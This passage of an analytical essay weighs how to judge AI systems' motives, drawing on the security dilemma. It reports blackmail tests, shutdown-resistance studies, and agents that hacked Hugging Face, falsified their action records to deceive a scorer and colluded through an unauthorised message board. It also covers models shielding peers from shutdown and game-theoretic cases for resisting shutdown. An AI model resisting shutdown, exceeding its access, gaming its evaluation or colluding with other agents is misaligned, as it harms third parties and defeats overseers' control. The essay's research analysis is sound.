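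Anthropic had also built the scenarios so that the model had few ways to avoid both failure and harm. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how often a model would do such things in actual use. Comparing the conditions is more useful, since their artificial features were much the same. The comparison suggests that both a threat to the agent and a threat to its goal can lead to harmful conduct. An observer who saw only the blackmail could not tell which threat had prompted it.

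### The dispute over shutdown

In 2025, Palisade Research, which studies risky behaviour in AI systems, tested whether models would let someone switch them off. While a model worked through a series of simple maths problems, a message warned that its next request for a problem would trigger a shutdown. Palisade counted the model as resisting if it got around the shutdown and answered more problems. OpenAI's o3 often resisted, and sometimes did so even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

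*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports Palisade's full results from more than 100,000 trials of 13 models. Some models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes resisted shutdown. Resistance varied widely between models, and the wording of the instructions affected all the results.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that ambiguous instructions explained what looked like self-preservation. The user had asked the model to finish the problems and had also asked it to accept a shutdown that would prevent this, without saying which mattered more. They built a similar test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through 1,000 episodes of each version:

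| What the instructions said | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, and the shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

The 7% figure overstates how much the model resisted, because the DeepMind researchers counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, including harmless steps such as saving work or handing in answers early. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, so the two sets of rates are not directly comparable.

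The last two rows are the most relevant to motive. An agent that wanted to survive for its own sake would have had the most reason to resist when it faced being wiped, and would still have had a reason after finishing its task. Gemini did not resist in either case. o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, in 500 episodes of each condition. Since there was no resistance in 1,000 independent episodes, the true rate is probably below 0.3%.

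The researchers found a further explanation in Gemini's reasoning, which raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in 33% of the episodes where the model failed to comply without any advance instruction. Gemini complied far more often when the instructions told it to allow a shutdown, but its reasoning raised the same possibility in 89% of the remaining failures. A model may therefore get around a shutdown because it treats doing so as part of the task, without any drive to survive.

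Palisade had also been testing clearer instructions, which reduced resistance but did not eliminate it. OpenAI's reasoning models often still resisted when told that allowing the shutdown took priority over every other instruction. When the DeepMind researchers tried Palisade's wording in their own test, it worked less well than theirs. Palisade also found that models were less likely to obey the instruction when it appeared in the *system prompt*, where developers normally put standing rules, than in the user's message.

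Ambiguity therefore explains much of the resistance but probably not all of it, because Palisade's strictest instruction left little doubt about priorities. But a model can fail to follow a clear instruction without valuing its own survival, for example because training has heavily rewarded it for finishing tasks. Palisade's abstract describes models that subverted the shutdown to complete their tasks. The two groups disagree less about motive than their dispute suggests.

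Some AI safety researchers objected to the DeepMind analysis that a model that resists shutdown only to finish its task is still behaving as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. They pointed out that an instruction about shutdown addresses one harmful means to an end, and that developers would have to foresee all the others. Nanda replied that he would be much less worried about agents whose goals come from their instructions, because developers could set limits in plain language. He was more concerned about agents that carry a goal of their own from one situation to the next.

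These experiments leave open whether such an agent already exists. The DeepMind researchers allowed that Gemini might have had a mild preference for survival that its tendency to follow instructions outweighed. Generalising from the models that did resist is also hard. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, but argues that most of Palisade's results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also questions whether the experiments support the much stronger claim that future systems will resist even when doing so would lead to an existential catastrophe.

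### The attack on Hugging Face

The incident that produced the most evidence about motive happened during a test of something else. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when some of them broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, where they had access to about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning.

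OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Each had to break into a test program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Many of the tasks were impossible because the specified weakness could not be used to get the flag. Agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave one another messages. About 1,200 agents eventually used this unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

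METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to steal answers. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce the flag for any task. But after reading the paper describing the test, they believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. They hoped to find information about that check in Hugging Face's systems so that they could deceive it.

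Part of METR's evidence comes from the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. AI agents working for the investigators sorted the reasons they found there, and most agents had several:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
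| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The analysis classified about 60 agents as motivated mainly by the scorer and about 30 as motivated mainly by solutions or earlier attempts. METR warns that these two motives were often hard to separate and that it did not have time to check the classifications carefully. The analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model behind about 5% of the agents involved. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that the model had been deceptive.

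The underlying reasoning is still better evidence than the explanations in Payne's game. Payne asked his models for a rationale, whereas these agents were working out what to do next. They worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but did little to disguise their reasoning, apparently because they did not expect the scorer to read it. They also wrote things that made them look bad. One acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

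METR's conclusion would have been much weaker if it had rested on conduct alone. As far as METR could tell, the agents were wrong about the scorer, because OpenAI's version did not check how they had obtained the flag and would have given them full marks for submitting it. Someone who knew this, but not what the agents believed, would have seen them break into another company and collect its passwords when they already had everything they needed. That would have looked like a desire for access for its own sake.

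Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from its logs, and early public accounts described the agents as hunting for answers or trying to cheat. Those accounts were close to METR's, so the agents' conduct and its setting were informative. But an agent would have looked for many of the same private files whether it was seeking answers or studying the scorer. METR needed the agents' messages and reasoning to tell which aim came first.

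Some of the conduct fits METR's explanation better than it fits a general appetite for power. The agents that first looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. An agent that wanted access for its own sake would have had just as much reason to look when its task was possible. One of the main coordinators also seemed to lose interest in the attack once other agents found no link between Hugging Face and the test. But its transcript ended soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

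However, once the message board existed, an agent's own task explained less of what it did. Of 533 agents that had been active on the board before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. Agents often shared discoveries that did not improve their own scores, and some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail. METR describes the agents as generally inclined to help their "peers". An OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases, so some may have treated requests from other agents as instructions.

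The sacrifices are weaker evidence of altruism than they first appear. Coordinators looked for volunteers among agents that had almost used up their budgets. Many volunteers also believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway because they had seen the flag. One such agent had a large budget left but concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent that still expected to pass abandoned a similar experiment because it judged the risk to its own task too high.

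Concern for other AI systems may not be limited to this incident. Fortune (2026) reports that University of California researchers found models acting to protect other models from shutdown. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying human behaviour or might have a general aversion to harming other agents. If so, AI agents can have motives other than fear for themselves and ambition, and an agent that would let operators shut it down might still resist the shutdown of another.

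One of the investigators also wrote about the incident on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, republished the post. A reader there suggested a simpler explanation, which was that the agents were trying very hard to complete their tasks and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do it. This explanation fits most of what METR found, but it does not explain why the agents tried so hard to pass the test. METR did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances.

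One test would be to tell the same agents that the scorer accepts any correct flag and see whether they still break into other systems. If they stopped, their false belief about the scorer would explain the attack, but if they continued, they would look much more like expansionists. METR could not run this test on the model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and no longer allowed researchers to use it.

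## How should one act toward a counterpart whose motive cannot be determined?

A government that cannot tell whether its rival is a security-seeker or an expansionist still has to choose how to treat it. Suppose it can deter the rival, for instance by moving forces to the border, or reassure it by pulling them back. The costs in this example are invented:

| | Rival is an expansionist | Rival is a security-seeker |
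|---|---|---|
| **Deter** | 2 | 4 |
| **Reassure** | 10 | 0 |

Deterrence does more harm against a security-seeker than against an expansionist because it provokes hostility that would not otherwise have existed. Suppose deterrence brings a loss of 4 against a security-seeker and 2 against an expansionist, while reassurance brings a loss of 10 against an expansionist and none against a security-seeker. If e is the probability that the rival is an expansionist, deterrence has an expected loss of 2e + 4(1 − e), or 4 − 2e, and reassurance has an expected loss of 10e. Deterrence is therefore better when e is above one third. A government that puts e at 40% should deter its rival, even though it thinks the rival is more likely to be a security-seeker.

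In general, the threshold is h/(h + g). Here h is the extra cost of deterring a security-seeker instead of reassuring it, and g is the extra cost of reassuring an expansionist instead of deterring it. In the example, h is 4 and g is 8. Changing one or two of the costs can move the threshold a long way:

| Change to the example | Deter if e is above |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| Reassuring an expansionist costs 100 | 4% |
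| Deterring a security-seeker costs 16 | 67% |
| Deterring an expansionist costs 8 | 67% |
| Reassuring an expansionist and deterring a security-seeker each cost 100 | 51% |

Officials who agree about a rival's motive can therefore disagree about policy, for example because they differ over how much a concession in one dispute would weaken their country in others. In his 1992 article, Glaser noted that a state's credibility is tightly connected across disputes in the deterrence model but has little connection across them in the spiral model. If giving way on one border encourages an expansionist to make demands on three more, the loss from reassuring it may be far above 10.

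### The case for assuming the worst

The second row of that table contains the usual argument for assuming the worst. If a state could lose its independence by making a mistaken concession, even a 5% chance that its rival is an expansionist justifies deterrence. Posen's advice to assume the worst is easier to defend as a rule about how to act than as a rule about what to believe.

Motives can also change. Current Affairs' *What Everyone Should Know About the ‘Security Dilemma’* (2024) points out that Russia might therefore have reason to fear even a peaceful NATO. If there is a 5% chance each year that expansionists will permanently take over a security-seeking government, the probability of facing an expansionist passes one third after eight years. But this is a reason to deter now only if defences take years to rebuild, and a government that could restore them in one year can wait and watch.

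Critics reply that assuming the worst creates enemies. According to Glaser's 1992 article, insecurity makes war more likely because insecure states compromise less, use more confrontational tactics in crises and have more reason to start preventive wars. Those who argue for assuming the worst often consider how disastrous a failure to deter would be, but not how disastrous a war caused by insecurity would be. If the two would be equally ruinous, the threshold is close to one half, as in the table's last row.

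The 1992 article argues that a policy can shift the balance between factions in the rival state as well as change its leaders' minds. It cites Jack Snyder's suggestion that arms control talks could help civilians gain influence over Soviet defence policy. By the same reasoning, a threat such as a military buildup could help the hawks.

Assuming the worst also destroys evidence, because a government that deters every rival will see frightened security-seekers arm along with the expansionists.

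### Policies that tolerate a mistake

A government may have a third option that works tolerably against both types, though it is best against neither. Suppose it can build fortifications that would stop an invasion but are useless for starting one. Against an expansionist, its loss is 3, because fortifications deter slightly less well than forces that can strike back. Against a security-seeker, its loss is 1, mostly in money. If e is the probability that the rival is an expansionist, the expected loss is 1 + 2e, which is lower than under either deterrence or reassurance whenever e is between 12.5% and 75%. A government should therefore choose deterrence or reassurance only if it is fairly sure of its rival's motive.

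In his 2024 essay, Glaser recommends defensive strategies, unilateral restraint and agreements that limit the size and offensive features of forces. His example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union essentially banned missile defences that would have threatened each other's ability to retaliate. In this case defensive weapons were the more threatening kind, because they could have protected a country that struck first. Glaser pointed out in 1992 that a purely defensive strategy has most of the features of cooperation even when a state adopts it alone, so a government need not wait for its rival to sign an agreement.

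Firmness works better when paired with a conditional guarantee. A threat deters only if the rival can avoid the harm by holding back. Suppose a government threatens a loss of 10 in response to any attack, but the rival thinks there is a 70% chance of suffering that loss even if it holds back. Restraint then saves the rival only 3 on average. A believable promise to leave it alone if it holds back would raise that saving to 10. The promise strengthens deterrence against an expansionist and reduces a security-seeker's fear, so it helps a government that does not know which it faces.

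A small first step, of the size discussed earlier, can also help a government decide. Suppose a concession causes a loss of 1 if the rival is an expansionist and no loss if it is a security-seeker, and that 80% of security-seekers would return it but only 30% of expansionists would. If e starts at 40%, it falls to 20% when the rival reciprocates, and the government should then reassure the rival. Otherwise e rises to 70%, and the government should deter. The average loss from this approach, including the concession, is 2.64, compared with 3.2 for deterring at once. If e had started above 57%, deterrence would have been the better choice whatever the rival did, so the concession would have been wasted.

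But a government that could build the fortifications has no reason to make this concession. Fortifications are still the best policy at both 20% and 70%, so the rival's response would not change the government's choice. In general, a government gains less from learning which type of rival it faces when it has a policy that works well against both.

### Glaser on China and Russia

In his 2024 essay, Glaser objects to classifying states as either greedy or security-seeking, because many are both, probably including the main rivals of the United States. Holding back such a state's ambitions requires a strong deterrent, but the deterrent may frighten the state and so make it harder to deter. Restraint alone would be too risky, because the state could take it for weakness.

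Knowing that a rival is mixed, both fearful and expansionist, helps less than knowing that it has only one of these motives. Suppose a government would lose 5 by deterring a mixed state and 8 by reassuring it. Even if the government were certain it faced a mixed state, it would still lose 5, compared with 2 against a known expansionist and nothing against a known security-seeker. Glaser noted in a 1992 article that a state may end up with the same policy whether it knows that its rival has both motives or does not know which of the two the rival has.

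If Russia is a mixed state, Glaser thinks the West probably never had a good way to prevent the invasion of Ukraine. NATO could not defend Ukraine by purely defensive means because Ukraine was outside the alliance, and admitting it would have made Russia less secure. NATO instead held out the prospect of membership without granting it. Glaser thinks this may have combined the disadvantages of admitting Ukraine and excluding it, since it could frighten Russia without doing enough to deter it. He acknowledges that some readings of these cases rest on contested assessments of events.

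Glaser thinks China and the United States should find it easy to avoid competing for security, because an ocean separates them, they are roughly equal in power, and both can have nuclear forces that would survive an attack. Taiwan is the exception, because even purely defensive weapons there would alarm China, since they could make Taiwan more willing to declare independence. A policy like the fortifications therefore loses most of its advantage. Glaser sees "no options in between" strengthening Taiwan's defences, which risks a major war, and ending the US commitment, which might invite an invasion.

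That may be too pessimistic. The United States could combine stronger defences with a promise not to support a Taiwanese declaration of independence, which would address part of the fear he describes. But China would have to believe the promise, and even then it would not satisfy China's wish for unification.

### Would legal rights remove an AI system's reason to strike first?

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, apply similar reasoning to AI systems whose goals differ from people's. At present such a system is its developer's property. The developer has good reason to switch it off or retrain it, so the system has reason to resist, and the police and courts would side with the developer. Salib and Goldstein think a capable enough system would therefore try to disempower humanity before humanity could stop it.

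They model this as a prisoner's dilemma. Humans and the AI system each get 3,000 if they leave each other alone and 1,000 if they attack each other. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. "Attack" includes a human decision to switch the system off. The AI system has an expansionist's payoffs, although it may want the extra resources only for some harmless project.

Threatening to punish such a system would not help, because it already expects to be shut down. Salib and Goldstein also reject the most obvious concession, a right not to be switched off. Under their version of this right, humans still make the system work for them but treat it less harshly. The system obeys only if it gets more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and humans prefer this arrangement to leaving it alone only if they keep more than 3,000. Both conditions can be met when a one-sided attack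 yields 5,000 but not when it yields 3,999, although the game is still a prisoner's dilemma in that case. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, since any improvement in the system's position would leave them worse off.

They propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. An AI system might, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing time. Courts can enforce small exchanges like this, but a mutual promise not to destroy each other would be useless because no court would survive to enforce it. In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which the AI system no longer has a reason to strike first unless it expects an attack.

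The model leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges were needed, but that is true only if the future counts for nearly as much as the present. If each exchange has a 0.1% chance of being the last, all future trade is worth 3,000 on average, and adding more exchanges cannot raise that to 5,000. The payoffs are only illustrative, and more valuable exchanges would raise the total. But an AI system that expects a newer model to replace it soon has little future trade to protect.

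Even in the stag hunt, an AI system needs some trust in humans. If continued trade is worth 6,000, the system should cooperate only if it puts the chance that humans will cooperate at 50% or more. If trade is worth 10,000, a 17% chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest granting rights early, while AI systems are still too weak to threaten anyone. Humans could exploit such systems instead, so trading with them would be a costly signal of peaceful intentions. In a footnote, however, they allow that trading with weak systems might be more profitable than dominating them, in which case humans would give up nothing by trading. They argue that trade would still show that humans gain from cooperation.

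### Objections to AI rights

An AI system could use its rights to become rich and then attack from a stronger position. Salib and Goldstein accept this, but think a system of moderate power would first have to become so strong that it had little to fear from a conflict and nothing to gain from trade. To prevent this, they would attach duties to the rights. AI systems could not improve their own abilities without human oversight or invest in weapons, and they might have to log how they used their computing power. Salib and Goldstein also oppose giving them rights to privacy, self-improvement or unsupervised copying. Once a system has property, it has something to lose by breaking these rules. *Beyond Control*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point about fines.

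Salib and Goldstein argue that AI rights are more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it, partly because conflict is practically certain without rights in their model. That result depends on starting from a prisoner's dilemma, and they acknowledge that other models are possible. If the two sides began in a stag hunt, they might have kept the peace without rights, and granting rights could then strengthen an AI system that would otherwise have been easier to control.

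Trade also restrains an AI system only while people have something to sell it. Salib and Goldstein think this could last long after AI systems surpass humans at every task, because a system whose time is extremely valuable may still gain by paying people to do its less valuable work. But if AI systems were short of energy, the energy needed to keep humans alive could be worth more to them than human work. Even without violence, AI systems could buy up farmland for data centres and leave people unable to feed themselves. The blogger guive argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AI systems that owned property would have a reason not to undermine the system that protected it. But even if they respected property rights for that reason, people might not own enough to live on.

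An expansionist that values control for its own sake is harder to win over through trade than one that wants resources for a project. If a one-sided attack were worth 50,000 to it, it would need 16,667 exchanges, rather than 1,667, before peace became the better choice. If it cared only about control, no amount of trade would be enough. Salib and Goldstein also concede that rights would not restrain a system strong enough to defeat humanity with little loss to itself. They consider current systems too weak to compete strategically with humans, but they published before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which agents did serious damage, although OpenAI was able to deactivate the model afterwards.

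### Anthropic's promise to preserve its models

Developers can offer some reassurance without changing the law. In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it behaves, so by keeping them Anthropic could run a retired model again. The company also promised to interview models before retiring them and record their preferences, but it did not promise to act on them.

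Anthropic gave four reasons. The first was that, in tests, some Claude models had misbehaved when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Claude Opus 4 objected most strongly when its successor would not share its values, and it preferred to argue its case by ethical means when it could. The second and third reasons were that some users value particular models and that researchers can still learn from old ones. The fourth, which Anthropic called the most speculative, was that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally.

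Anthropic has since gone further for Claude Opus 3. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, it retired the model in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users. It also gave the model a newsletter, because the model had asked for somewhere to share its "musings and reflections". Anthropic has not promised to do the same for other models.

A promise to keep a model's weights protects its existence but not its work. An agent that wants only to prove theorems can't prove any while it is stored, so it gains little from the promise unless it expects to run again or expects its successor to continue the work.

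Suppose an agent values continuing to run at 100 and permanent deletion at 0, and an attempt to avoid shutdown has a 20% chance of success. Without a promise from Anthropic to keep its weights, the agent gains 20 on average by trying. Now suppose that, with the promise, the agent sees a 25% chance that Anthropic will keep its weights and one day run it again at full value. If a failed attempt led to deletion, the agent would do better to accept shutdown, which is worth 25, than to try, which is worth 20. But Anthropic's commitment mentions no exception for models that misbehave. An agent that tries and fails keeps its 25% chance, so trying is worth 40 (20 from success plus 80% of 25). The promise therefore reduces the gain from resisting from 20 to 15. This would change the agent's decision only if it had another reason not to resist, such as an aversion to deceiving people, with a weight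 between 15 and 20.

Making preservation conditional on good behaviour would give the agent a stronger incentive. But it would also mean deleting the models that researchers most need to study, and an agent that wrongly expected to be accused of misconduct would have nothing more to lose by misbehaving. Neither conditional nor unconditional preservation would restrain an expansionist that valued taking control at 1,000, because its attempt would be worth at least 200, while even a certain return to service would be worth only 100.

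### Would an AI system believe these promises?

Anthropic describes preserving model weights as a "small and low-cost first step". Because the cost is low, Anthropic has little temptation to break its promise, which makes the promise more believable. But a developer that cared nothing for its models could make the same promise, so it is weak evidence of motive. Keeping a retired model in service is stronger evidence, because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models. Anthropic has done this with Opus 3, but that model was unusually popular, so its treatment is weaker evidence of what will happen to others. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, wrote that the company had gone beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs, but that much remained to be done.

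An AI system also has particular reasons to doubt assurances. It usually cannot check whether a company has kept a file, and safety researchers often put models in invented situations and tell them false things. A model that has learned about this practice may distrust a real assurance too. A long record of kept promises could help, especially if later models learned about it in training.

If benign agents did believe the promise, an agent's later conduct would be better evidence of its motive. Suppose that 10% of agents are expansionists, and that without any promise 60% of expansionists and 30% of benign agents would resist shutdown. An operator who saw an agent resist should put the chance that it was an expansionist at 18%. If a promise reduced those rates to 50% and 5%, the same conduct would raise the chance to 53%. Compliance would remain weak evidence, because it would lower the chance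 only from 10% to about 6%, with or without the promise.

Legal rights could have a similar effect, because an AI system that steals computing power when it could have earned some by contract has fewer innocent explanations for the theft. As with other resources, observers would learn more from how the systems used their earnings than from how much they earned, which is one advantage of the logs that Salib and Goldstein propose.

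An operator who wrongly assumed that agents believed a promise would treat their resistance as stronger evidence of expansionism than it is. In the shutdown example, the operator would put the chance of expansionism at 53% when the right figure was still 18%. Retirement interviews might reveal whether a model believes what Anthropic has told it, but Anthropic acknowledges that a model's answers may depend on how far it trusts the company.
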